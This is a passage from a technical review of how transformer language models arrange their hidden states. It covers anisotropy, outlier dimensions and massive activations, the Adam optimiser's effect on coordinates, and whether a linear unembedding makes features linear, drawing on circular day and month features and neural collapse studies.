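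In the four-token example, suppose A comes next in 70% of contexts and each other token in 10%. If all hidden states start at the origin, the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, and the average push on the hidden states is (0.6, 0). They all drift toward A before the model has learned anything about individual contexts.

The shared component remains useful afterwards. If m is the average final hidden state, the log-odds of two tokens split into a fixed part and a part that depends on the context:

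log(p_a / p_b) = (w_a − w_b) · m + (w_a − w_b) · (h − m).

The first term acts as an output bias that can keep common tokens likely. The formula does not determine the length of m, because a vector half as long has the same effect if the token vectors differ twice as much along it. It also does not explain why m would lie along particular coordinates.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for this effect in the last layers of eight models. They ran 50,000 Wikipedia passages through each model and counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median absolute value was in the top 1% of absolute values across all coordinates and passages. This criterion excludes massive activations because it requires extreme values in at least half of the passages.

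They then set the outlier dimensions to zero and measured how often the model's top prediction was the correct next token. The table also lists whether each model ties its input and output matrices.

| Model | Tied | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model (%) | Accuracy, outliers zeroed (%) | Distinct predictions, full model | Distinct predictions, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
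| Pythia-12B | No | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | No | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| StableLM 2 12B | No | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 8,029 | 1,821 |
| OPT-13B | Yes | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 8,229 | 8,539 |

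In the first five models, zeroing the outlier coordinates lowered accuracy and made the predictions more varied, because the models predicted common tokens less often. In Pythia-12B, the rank correlation between a token's frequency in the corpus and how often the model predicted it fell from 0.70 to 0.53. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

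In the reverse test, with every coordinate except the 36 outliers set to zero, Pythia-12B predicted only 195 distinct tokens and chose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Its accuracy was 4.7%. The highest accuracy in this test was 7.4%, for OLMo 2. "The" and "a" together make up 7.5% of the correct answers, so the outliers alone carry little beyond a preference for common words.

Macocco and colleagues also examined how a model overcomes this preference. In contexts where Pythia-12B predicts "States", the outliers still add about 5 to the logit of "the" and only a little to that of "States". The other 5,084 coordinates raise the logit of "States" relative to that of "the" by more than enough to offset this difference. The outliers therefore behave like the fixed term in the equation above. In OLMo 2, the outliers lower the logits of all the tokens examined, but lower those of common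 tokens less. This has the same effect because the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

The result does not hold for every model. In OPT and Gemma 2, the outliers contribute almost nothing to the logits, and in StableLM 2, removing them makes predictions less varied. Of the eight models, only OPT and Gemma 2 have tied embeddings, a pattern that Macocco and colleagues do not discuss. Tying might matter because a frequency signal in the shared matrix would also enter every input embedding. But two models are too few to tell, and Gemma 2 also differs in that Google trained it partly to imitate a larger model.

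Older results are also mixed. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed individual coordinates and compared the output distributions before and after. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had a negligible effect on the predictions. This can happen if a coordinate has nearly the same entry in every token vector, because its contributions then cancel in the softmax, however large the coordinate is. In a 2022 study, Giovanni Puccetti and others found that BERT tended to predict more common tokens without its outliers, the opposite of the later finding.

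The training history of Pythia-12B also shows that the model learned to favor common words before most of its outliers appeared. At step 500, it had one outlier dimension but already predicted words such as "the" and "that" too often. At step 3,000 it had 22 outliers, but zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 8.7 points at the end of training. The output step favors a frequency bias, but something else must explain why a few very large coordinates later come to encode it.

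### Self-attention

Rare tokens in a large vocabulary do not seem to cause the anisotropy of hidden states, because models without such a vocabulary are anisotropic too. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested models that read characters or bytes, and all of them had a high mean cosine in at least one layer. The models that both read and predicted characters or bytes seemed to have even higher values than those that predicted words or pieces of words.

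These models still have an output step, because they predict items from a vocabulary. A byte vocabulary is small, but its items also differ greatly in frequency, so the shared push derived above still applies. The test counts against explanations that depend on a large vocabulary with many rare tokens.

Speech and image models are better evidence. Every layer in three families of speech models (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper) had a mean cosine of at least 0.2. Several image models with self-attention were clearly anisotropic, but MiT was isotropic and ViT nearly so. Most convolutional image models, which lack self-attention, were isotropic, with ResNet-50 as the exception. The word "inherent" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, but the results do show that anisotropy can arise without predicting words.

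Godey and colleagues propose that self-attention benefits from a shared component. Each position has a query vector and a key vector, and a softmax over the dot products of a query with the keys determines how much attention each position receives. When they added a constant vector to all inputs of an untrained layer, attention concentrated on fewer positions as the constant grew. During the training of a BERT model, the average query and the average key came to point in the same or opposite directions while attention became sharper.

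The algebra supports only part of this account. Write each query as the average query plus a remainder, q̄ + q′_i, and each key as k̄ + k′_j. The score that position i gives to position j is

q_i · k_j = q̄ · k̄ + q′_i · k̄ + q̄ · k′_j + q′_i · k′_j.

The first two terms are the same for every j, so they cancel in the attention softmax, just as a common shift of the token vectors cancels in the output softmax. Large aligned averages therefore cannot sharpen attention by themselves. The third term can, because it raises the scores of the same keys for every query. A shared component in the queries is useful if some keys stand out along it, as they do when most positions attend to the first token.

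Attention can also create similarity without any such benefit. Each attention output is a weighted average of vectors from many positions, which reduces the differences between them but preserves their common part. In the untrained layer, outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine than inputs at every size of the added constant, probably because of this averaging.

Godey and colleagues say that their analysis shows correlations and does not establish causes. They also report that anisotropy in some models, such as HuBERT, does not correlate across layers with the length of the average hidden state. Hidden states with a high mean cosine still share a direction, but the length of their unnormalised average also depends on their overall size, which can change from layer to layer for other reasons.

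Anemily Machina and Robert Mercer replied in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024) that self-attention does not make strong anisotropy inevitable, because the large Pythia models use ordinary self-attention and are more isotropic than comparable models. They attribute the difference to Pythia's untied embedding and unembedding matrices. GPT-2 fits this explanation, since its shared component is already present in the embedding layer. But untying cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not prevent rogue dimensions, as shown by Pythia-12B, which is untied and has 36 outlier dimensions in its last layer.

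### Adam and the coordinate axes

Neither token frequency nor self-attention explains why the shared component lies along individual coordinates. The coordinates of the residual stream should have no special role. If we rotate every vector that a layer writes to the residual stream and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it, the model computes the same function, provided that its normalisation treats all directions alike.

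Plain gradient descent preserves this symmetry. If we rotate the starting weights, their gradients and every later step rotate in the same way. Since the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, no coordinate should be more likely than any other direction to become extreme.

Adam breaks the symmetry because it rescales each parameter separately. If a gradient is (3,4), Adam's first step moves both parameters by the same distance η, so it points along (1,1) instead of (3,4). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5,0), the step points along the gradient. The path of training therefore depends on the axes, which makes the coordinates what interpretability researchers call a privileged basis.

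In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic considered three possible causes of these outliers, namely layer normalisation, rounding in low-precision arithmetic, and the Adam optimiser. They confidently ruled out the first two and tentatively concluded that Adam was the cause. Prannay Kaul and others tested this explanation in *From Attention to Activation* (2024) by modifying Adam to rescale gradients along rotated axes instead of the model's own coordinates. The large outliers mostly disappeared.

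These results are strong evidence that Adam's scaling aligns extreme values with coordinates. They don't show that Adam creates the shared component, which could remain without this scaling but be rotated so that it spreads over many coordinates. If so, measures of extreme coordinates would improve while the mean cosine similarity stayed high.

Once the outliers exist, ordinary parameters maintain them. Macocco and colleagues looked for unusually large entries in the parameters of Pythia-12B's last layer and final normalisation. The final normalisation had 39 such entries in its bias, 20 of them in outlier dimensions, and 52 in its weights, 16 of them in outlier dimensions. The main output directions of the last feed-forward network also had large entries in outlier dimensions. Normalisation weights act on individual coordinates, so they too can favour particular axes, even if they are not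 the original cause of the outliers.

Adam also affects the unembedding, where it scales updates unequally across tokens and so moves the average token vector. This effect is separate from the alignment of hidden states with coordinates, which comes from unequal scaling across the d positions within a vector. An optimiser could correct either effect without correcting the other.

### Massive activations and the protected channel

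Massive activations are more extreme and much rarer than rogue dimensions. Mingjie Sun and others described them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They appear within the first few layers, reach thousands of times the median value, and stay almost constant through most of the network. They occur at fixed coordinates and at a few token positions, usually the first. Setting just the largest few to zero makes the model's performance collapse.

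Massive activations are closely connected with attention sinks, which are positions that receive a large share of attention whatever they contain. An attention head can attend to a sink when it has nothing useful to retrieve. The unembedding is an unlikely cause of massive activations, since the final hidden state at the first position affects only one prediction. Macocco and colleagues also found no massive activations in the last layers of the eight models they studied, using a criterion from earlier work.

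Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations or merely tend to develop them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested one version of the second view, that massive activations arise because the residual stream has two conflicting uses, holding intermediate results and supplying the final answer. If so, giving the answer a separate channel should remove them.

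Vemula's model keeps two vectors at each position. Layers can write to and erase from the scratch vector D. The protected vector C starts at zero, and each layer can only add to it:

C_ℓ = C_{ℓ−1} + c_ℓ P(D_ℓ).

The gate c_ℓ lies between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map that initially copies D unchanged. By the end of training, the unembedding takes only C as input. Vemula compared this design with a standard model and with one that normalises queries and keys, which is known to shrink outliers. Another version penalised additions to C more heavily.

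The table shows the results for models with 290 million parameters. The size ratio is the largest average coordinate divided by the median one. Persistence is the share of layers in which the same coordinate is the largest. The last column gives that coordinate's size at the first token divided by its average size over all tokens.

| Vector measured | Size ratio | Persistence | First-token ratio |
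|---|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 28.3 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Protected vector C | 7.0 | 0.58 | 3.36 |
| Protected vector C, heavier penalty | 6.3 | 0.96 | 4.69 |
| Scratch vector D | 17.8 | 0.50 | 2.63 |

The protected vector still had outliers. Its largest coordinate was the same one as in the scratch vector, and was more than three times as large at the first token as on average. The ratio was similar in the 160-million-parameter version, at 3.04. Vemula concludes that models rebuild massive activations wherever they read their answer from, and that this supports the view that the activations serve a function.

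The design allows a simpler explanation. The protected vector is a sum of transformed copies of the scratch vector, and the transformation starts as a plain copy. An outlier in D will therefore appear at the same coordinate of C unless training removes it. If the outlier does little harm there, there is little pressure to remove it during training. The experiment shows that a protected channel does not filter out the outlier, but it does not show that decoding requires it.

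The heavier penalty may have raised persistence from 0.58 to 0.96 simply because layers that add less to C change it less, so the same coordinate stays largest in more layers. This would not directly explain the higher first-token ratio.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The standard model's outlier had a first-token ratio of 1.01, so it was about as large at the first token as elsewhere, which resembles a rogue dimension more than a massive activation. Vemula trained only one model per configuration, and the 290-million-parameter models had a higher perplexity than the smaller ones (about 56 compared with 41), which suggests they were undertrained. A better test would start with a model that clearly has massive activations, give C a map that does not begin as a copy, and delete the outlier from C after training to see whether predictions get worse.

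Other interventions show that models do not always need such large activations. Vemula cites results in which learned biases in attention removed them from small GPT-2 models. Kaul and others changed the attention softmax, which removed the attention sinks but left the massive activations. Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but neither seems strictly necessary for the other.

### Whether anisotropy is useful

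Researchers first treated anisotropy mainly as a defect. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) summarise a more favourable view, that a concentrated representation may reflect a useful reduction in complexity, since fine-tuning often succeeds when it changes a model in only a few directions. They also cite work by William Rudman and Carsten Eickhoff in which keeping or increasing anisotropy during training improved performance on many tasks.

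According to Bernas and colleagues, *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) shows that isotropy can conflict with grouping vectors into clusters and with separating them linearly. For example, suppose hidden states for positive reviews gather around a vector c and those for negative reviews around −c. The variance is then largest along c, so the space is not isotropic. But with equal numbers of both kinds, the average hidden state and the mean cosine similarity are both zero. The argument therefore favours an uneven spread of information, but not a direction that all hidden states share.

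Bernas and colleagues' theory is less favourable than their summary. They model representations near a token as points on a curved surface and argue that common tokens stay close to the centre of their region, where the surface looks flat. Training then strengthens the flat directions and neglects the curvature, which they describe as a loss of expressivity. As evidence, they report that the input embeddings of common tokens move less between checkpoints in Pythia and SmolLM2 models, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the token's average position. But in the larger of two EuroBERT models, the correlation was about +0.1.

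Their main experiment compares weight gradients along the principal directions of the hidden states with gradients along an equal number of perpendicular directions. Early in training, the gradient energy was often more than ten times larger along the principal directions. This ratio usually fell later in training, for example from 20.6 to 1.6 in the last layer of the larger EuroBERT model.

Part of this result follows from the definition of the gradient. For a linear layer, the gradient is a sum of products of backpropagated errors and input vectors. If the inputs vary mostly along a few directions, the gradient will usually be large along the same directions, whatever the loss. The experiment shows how an existing imbalance can reinforce itself, because the weights change fastest along the directions in which the inputs already vary most. It gives little evidence about where the imbalance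 came from or whether the model would do worse without it.

### How much the output step explains

In an untied model, the hidden states mainly influence the drift of token vectors, because Adam pushes most token vectors against any direction that the final hidden states share. The drift cannot by itself make hidden states anisotropic, because in exact arithmetic, shifting all token vectors equally does not change the training signal that earlier layers receive. In a tied model, the drift also enters the first layer.

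The output step is a more plausible cause of anisotropy in the last layer, where it could act through token frequency. In five of the eight models that Macocco and colleagues studied, the outlier dimensions clearly act as a bias towards common tokens, and most of them are not outliers in earlier layers. But the study did not measure how much these dimensions contribute to the mean cosine, which can differ from how much they affect predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel measured both in GPT-2 and found that the three dimensions that produce 97% of the last layer's mean cosine have almost no effect on the output. A frequency bias therefore cannot be the general reason for high cosines, even in the last layer.

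The output step probably explains little of the anisotropy in the middle layers directly. Speech models are anisotropic even though they don't predict words, massive activations depend on attention, and Adam's scaling acts on every parameter. The training signal passes through the unembedding before it reaches these layers, so the unembedding could influence them indirectly, but none of these experiments isolates that effect.

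A direct test would be to train a model with the logarithm of each token's training frequency added to its logit as a fixed bias. The model's predictions would then match the token frequencies almost from the start, removing most of the shared push on the final hidden states. The drop in mean cosine at each layer, relative to an otherwise identical model without the bias, would show how much of the anisotropy comes from learning token frequencies through the softmax.

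## Whether a linear unembedding makes features linear

The unembedding explains little of the anisotropy in middle layers, but people often credit it with another effect there. Since the output step is linear up to the softmax, they reason, it should make the model's features linear too. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every logit is a linear function of the final hidden state.
2. A feature that matters for prediction shifts the log-odds of some tokens by a steady amount.
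3. All layers write to one residual stream, so they share a format.
4. Therefore, features are linearly decodable at every layer.

Premise 1 is true of any model with an ordinary unembedding. Premises 2 and 3 hold for only some features, and the conclusion can be false even for a model that satisfies all three.

### What a linear last step guarantees

By the log-odds identity, premise 1 covers any comparison of two tokens, but not properties that involve groups of tokens, such as whether the next word will be French. In the four-token example, suppose A and C are French words and B and D are English. The log-odds of French over English are

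log(exp(z_A) + exp(z_C)) − log(exp(z_B) + exp(z_D)).

The log-odds of French over English are 1.32 at both h = (2,0) and h = (−2,0), so French is 3.8 times as likely as English at each point. At their midpoint, (0,0), the log-odds are 0. A linear readout that matched the values at both endpoints would give 1.32 there too, because its value at a midpoint is the average of its values at the endpoints. If all French token vectors lay on one side and all English ones on the other, the log-odds of French would be closer to linear. Training may produce such an arrangement, but the softmax doesn't require it.

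Premise 2 also gives less than it seems to. Suppose a feature adds δ to the log-odds of token a over token b in every context, and let h₁ and h₀ be the final hidden states with and without the feature. Then

(w_a − w_b) · (h₁ − h₀) = δ.

A constant shift in the log-odds between two tokens fixes only one component of the change in the hidden state. It doesn't guarantee that the feature is linearly decodable, because the rest of the context affects the same log-odds. If a plural subject always adds 3 to the log-odds of "are" over "is", but the rest of the context contributes anything from −5 to 5, then log-odds of 1 could come from a singular or a plural subject. A probe might use other token pairs to cancel the effect of the context, but the constant shift doesn't guarantee that suitable pairs exist.

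Many features have no fixed effect on the output. The word "Monday" makes Wednesday more likely than Thursday in "Two days from Monday is" and less likely than Thursday in "Three days from Monday is". The model needs to represent Monday in both prompts, but Monday's effect on the log-odds between any two days depends on the number in the prompt.

### A property stored as an exclusive-or

As premise 3 states, every layer adds to the same d coordinates, but different layers can store information there in different forms. For example, a model's middle layer might produce the hidden state (x₁, x₂, −1), where x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1. The property F is the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, so it holds when they differ. No linear probe can recover F from these four states, as the earlier example with the same four points showed, and the constant third coordinate doesn't help.

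The last feed-forward network then decodes F with two neurons, which compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). It adds both results to the third coordinate. Their sum is 2 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they are equal. Let w_a − w_b = (0, 0, 4):

| x₁, x₂ | F | Middle hidden state | State after the last layer | Log-odds of a over b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | No | (1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, −1) | −4 |
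| −1, −1 | No | (−1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, −1) | −4 |
| 1, −1 | Yes | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | 4 |
| −1, 1 | Yes | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 1) | 4 |

All these vectors have the same length, so a final normalisation that divides by length would only rescale the log-odds. F is not linearly decodable until the last layer has run, even though the logits are linear in the final hidden state, F shifts the log-odds by exactly 8 in every context, and all layers write to one residual stream.

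Real prompts can pose the same problem. Suppose one coordinate records whether a statement is true, and the other records whether the question is "Is this true?" or "Is this false?" The correct answer, yes or no, is then the exclusive-or of the two. More generally, a property that requires a nonlinear computation can't be linearly decodable before some layer has done that computation. Premise 3 could therefore support, at most, the claim that a feature is linearly decodable from the layer that computes it onwards. The example shows that even this isn't guaranteed, since a layer could compute F and store it as an exclusive-or for a later layer to decode.

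The shared residual stream creates some pressure towards linear storage. Skip connections carry each layer's output to the end, so a layer can change the prediction directly by adding a vector along the difference between two token vectors. Later layers also start with linear maps, so a single neuron can read a linearly decodable property, whereas the exclusive-or takes two. But this second pressure comes from the weights of all the layers that read the property and would exist without a linear unembedding. It may also be weak, since the exclusive-or needs only one extra neuron.

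### Days and months on a circle

Trained models store some features in forms that don't fit on a single line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions and examined the part of the hidden state that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's reconstruction, and the months did the same in another's.

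Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or not active together. A circle can't be split into independent parts because each coordinate limits the values the other can take. Latitude and longitude could vary independently, in which case they would count as two separate features.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. To intervene, they fitted a linear probe that maps the hidden state at the day's token to a point on a circle,

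(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)) for day k,

and moved that point to the position of another day. They set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all prompts, so that the model couldn't recover the original day from elsewhere. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can do the arithmetic.

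The circles count against the idea that every feature is one direction with a variable strength, but they are much weaker evidence against linear decodability, since Engels and colleagues used a linear probe to find the coordinates for their interventions. They also describe the features as linear in the sense of occupying a low-dimensional subspace.

The arrangement of the days on the circle determines what a linear probe can read from it. The score along Monday's direction is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for its neighbours Sunday and Tuesday, so a threshold of 0.8 identifies Monday. A probe can also separate the weekend from the other days, because a straight line can cut off two neighbouring points. It cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because those days alternate with others around the circle. It also cannot accurately predict the day's number from 1 (Monday) to 7 (Sunday).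 The best linear fit explains only 66% of the variance, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but differ by six on the scale. Other coordinates of the hidden state could let a linear probe do both.

A linear output rule may even help to create such circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embedding models such as word2vec, which score pairs of words with a dot product. Under the assumptions of their theory, the dot product of words i and j approximates

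log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur near each other and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. For the months, this quantity depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The vectors therefore need dot products that depend only on the interval, which a circle provides. For four seasons, the points (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1) give a dot product of 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones.

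The full theory also predicts progressively smaller pairs of coordinates that go around the circle two, three or more times. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings and in the internal representations of a large language model. The circle of months remained when they removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, because many other words also vary with the time of year. Their proofs cover only the word embedding models, but they show that a scoring rule linear in each vector doesn't force each concept onto its own line.

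*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents months and weekdays as circles at the input token but works out the answer with the same base-10 addition mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers. The interventions by Engels and colleagues therefore show that the circle encodes the starting day, but not that the model adds by moving around it.

The space between the days also seems to be mostly empty. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day's hidden state towards the previous and next day, as if the circle represented time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with prompts that gave a clock time and a day. Clock times moved the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as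 "very rainy", had a similar effect.

Almost all the variation with clock time (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle, mainly along a separate direction. Moving the hidden state around the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it along the component outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the time of day looks more like an ordinary linear feature, stored alongside the circle.

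When Gupta and colleagues moved the hidden state around the circle at constant speed in layer 2, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. The same movement in layer 28 changed the output more smoothly. They suspected that the steps arose because the output has seven discrete weekday tokens. Removing those tokens from the output reduced the stepping but did not eliminate it.

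### Why training could favour linear concepts

Even if the architecture doesn't force features to be linear, training might favour linear features. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues for this using a simplified model of language in which a set of binary concepts, such as royal and female, underlies all text. Each combination of concept values has its own token, so "king" and "queen" differ in only one concept. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royal but not female. The output step is the usual one, with one hidden state h for each kind of context and one token vector w for each token.

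One of their theorems starts from log-odds. Suppose the odds that a word is female are the same in every context that leaves the concept open. For every such context,

(w_queen − w_king) · h = δ and (w_woman − w_man) · h = δ.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the two difference vectors differ only in directions perpendicular to all these hidden states. The difference between "queen" and "king" therefore equals the difference between "woman" and "man" when both are projected onto the space that the hidden states span.

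The assumption holds when all concepts are statistically independent, which is rarely true of language. When concepts are dependent, Jiang and colleagues can prove only that the difference vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The assumption must also hold in contexts where neither word can occur. In their model, "man" and "woman" both have a probability of zero after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", so the training loss does not depend on the ratio of their predicted probabilities.

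Their main results avoid this assumption by using the way gradient descent handles impossible tokens. If a context fixes the concept female, "king" should have a probability of zero. The softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps increasing the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without reaching a minimum. Let h₁ be the hidden state of a context that fixes only female and h₀ that of a context that fixes only male. For each pair of tokens that differ only in this concept, with difference vector Δ, the simplified loss is

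exp(−Δ · h₁) + exp(Δ · h₀).

One theorem applies when h₁ and h₀ are fixed and training changes only the token vectors. In this case, gradient descent changes each difference vector Δ for the concept only along h₁ and h₀. The part of Δ in those directions grows without limit, while the rest keeps its starting value and becomes negligible by comparison. All the difference vectors therefore converge to the same direction, the one that separates h₁ from h₀ by the widest margin.

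For example, let h₁ = (1,0,0) and h₀ = (0,1,0), and suppose the difference vectors for two pairs of words start in opposite directions, at (0,0,1) and (0,0,−1). With very small steps, their first two coordinates become ln(1 + t) and −ln(1 + t), where t is the step size times the number of steps. The cosine between them rises from −1 to 0.84 at t = 10, 0.98 at t = 1,000 and 0.995 at t = 1,000,000. Because the coordinates grow logarithmically, the last part of the convergence is very slow, and practical training might stop well before the vectors fully align. Weight decay would also stop the vectors from growing without limit.

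A theorem about fixed hidden states can't explain how those states become linear. In another theorem, Jiang and colleagues let gradient descent train both the hidden states and the token vectors, starting from vectors that are orthogonal and of equal length. The difference vectors Δ then align with one another and with h₁ − h₀, so the concept changes the final hidden state in the same direction as it changes the token vectors.

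However, this theorem covers only two contexts, both of which leave every other concept open. A linear probe for the concept also has to work in other contexts, such as when the text has already fixed whether the person is royal. The theorem doesn't show that the concept changes the hidden state in the same direction in those contexts.

The evidence on that point comes from simulations by Jiang and colleagues. They generated data from random networks of three to seven concepts, most of which depended on one another, and trained models on every combination of concepts and every kind of context. They compared how one concept changed the vectors across different settings. The average cosine was 0.971 to 0.985 for hidden states, 0.972 to 0.997 for token vectors, and 0.973 to 0.990 between the two. Concepts therefore became almost perfectly linear without being independent. Training with Adam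 or on incomplete sets of contexts gave similar results.

The agreement, measured by cosine similarity, was much weaker in a real model, LLaMA-2-7B, than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues averaged the difference in hidden states between versions of the same passages in two languages. They compared this average with the average token-vector difference for each of 27 concepts, including translation between pairs of languages. The French–Spanish difference in hidden states aligned better with matching token concepts than with unrelated ones. The average change is therefore related to the token vectors, but individual passages could still change in quite different directions.

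### Where the loss would put final hidden states

Jiang and colleagues' theorems follow one concept at a time. Other researchers have asked where the loss would place all final hidden states if training continued to its optimum. The starting point is neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in image classifiers in 2020. When training continues long after a classifier has stopped making errors, its last layer tends towards a state with four properties:

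- All examples of a class have the same hidden state, the class mean.
- After subtracting the overall average, the class means have equal lengths and are as far apart as possible. With K classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1).
- The output vector of each class points in the same direction as its class mean.
- The classifier picks the class whose mean is nearest.

The arrangement of class means is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. For three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle. The arrangement is symmetric because the loss treats all wrong classes alike, so the mean for cats ends up as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for trucks.

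Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that language models meet none of the usual conditions for neural collapse. A full simplex allows at most d + 1 classes, where d is the model's width, but the vocabulary is much larger than that. Tokens differ greatly in frequency, the same context can have several continuations, and training usually ends long before the loss approaches its minimum. They measured how much collapse still occurs in models of 3.4 to 205 million parameters, trained on simple synthetic stories with 29,233 distinct tokens.

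The hidden states of contexts with the same next token became more tightly grouped, relative to the distance between groups, in larger models and with longer training. The class means also spread more evenly over the sphere, and the model's top prediction agreed more often with the nearest class mean. But the token vectors did not come to align with the class means as models grew. The average hidden state before a token therefore need not point along that token's vector, which matters for the argument from linear readout.

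These properties tended to improve as the validation loss fell. To rule out model size as the cause, Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of one small model that differed only in their random seeds. The evenness of the class means and the agreement with the nearest mean each explained about 49% of the variation in loss. The tightness of the groups explained only 19%, with a p-value of 0.049. That result could easily be chance, because they tested seven properties.

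Complete collapse would make a language model worse. In the story data, a comma follows "Once upon a time" about three quarters of the time. It also follows many other contexts, but much less often. If all these contexts had the same hidden state, the model would have to give the comma the same probability in all of them.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, derived the geometry that replaces the simplex when a context can have several next tokens. Among the tokens that follow a context in the training data, the log-odds have to match the logarithms of their frequency ratios, which are finite. Tokens that never follow it should have a probability of zero, so training keeps lowering their logits relative to the others. The part of the hidden state that lowers these logits depends only on which tokens follow the context, and it grows until it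 dominates. The hidden states of contexts with the same set of next tokens therefore converge to the same direction, even if the tokens' frequencies differ.

Suppose the next token is a comma 75% of the time and "there" 25% of the time in one context, and the shares are 10% and 90% in another. The log-odds of the comma are then 1.10 and −2.20. If the growing part has length R along one axis and the second axis holds these log-odds, the hidden states are (R, 1.10) and (R, −2.20). Their cosine similarity is 0.23 for R = 2 and 0.99 for R = 20. The second coordinate separates the contexts equally well for both values of R, so a linear probe can still tell them apart when the cosine is close to 1.

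Zhao and colleagues also use this theory to give a partial account of meaning. They propose that the similarity of two contexts approximately follows the overlap between their sets of possible next tokens. "She ate the" and "He cooked the" would be close because many of the same foods can follow. They confirmed the predicted pattern in a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, trained almost to the lowest possible loss. The theory requires a model's width to be at least as large as its vocabulary. This transformer met that condition with a width of 128, but real language models don't.

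### Semantic structure that fades

The overlap account has trouble explaining long contexts. A passage of a thousand tokens almost never occurs twice, so the training data usually contain only one next token for it. If every context has one correct next token, the optimum should be a simplex in which contexts are close only when they share that token.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this case with three artificial languages in *Structure Before Collapse*. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs consists of a unique number, a colour word and a shape word, and the correct output is one of eight labels such as red circle. The colour words are variants such as dark red and light red, so the model never sees the general category. If the geometry of the hidden states reflects meaning, the hidden state for a red circle should be closer to the one for a red square than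 to the one for a blue square. If it reflects only the labels, the two distances should be equal.

Early in training, the final hidden states were arranged by meaning. In some models, the correlation between the measured similarities and the semantic prediction came close to 1. With further training, this correlation fell and the hidden states moved towards the simplex. The largest models showed both phases most clearly, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the early semantic structure. Models trained on the other two languages, which had simple grammars, went through the same phases, although some semantic structure remained at the end.

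Features can remain linearly decodable even when the semantic geometry is lost. In a full simplex of eight labels, any two class means have a cosine of −1/7. A probe equal to the sum of the four red means scores 1 − 3/7 = 4/7 on every red label and −4/7 on every blue one, so it still recovers colour perfectly. The same construction works for any division of the eight labels into two groups of four, including a random one. Collapse does erase the difference between dark red and light red, because inputs that differ only in shade have the same label.

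At full collapse, a linear probe succeeds for a property if and only if the next token determines that property. A probe's success at the last layer would then not show whether the property had any special role in the model. A language model can't reach this extreme, because its vocabulary is far too large for a simplex in d dimensions.

It is also unclear how much of the later phase applies to language models. The artificial models saw the same small dataset 10,000 times, whereas language models see most of their training text at most a few times. Language models may therefore stay in something like the early, semantic phase, but *Structure Before Collapse* leaves this question open.

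### Hidden states that can move freely

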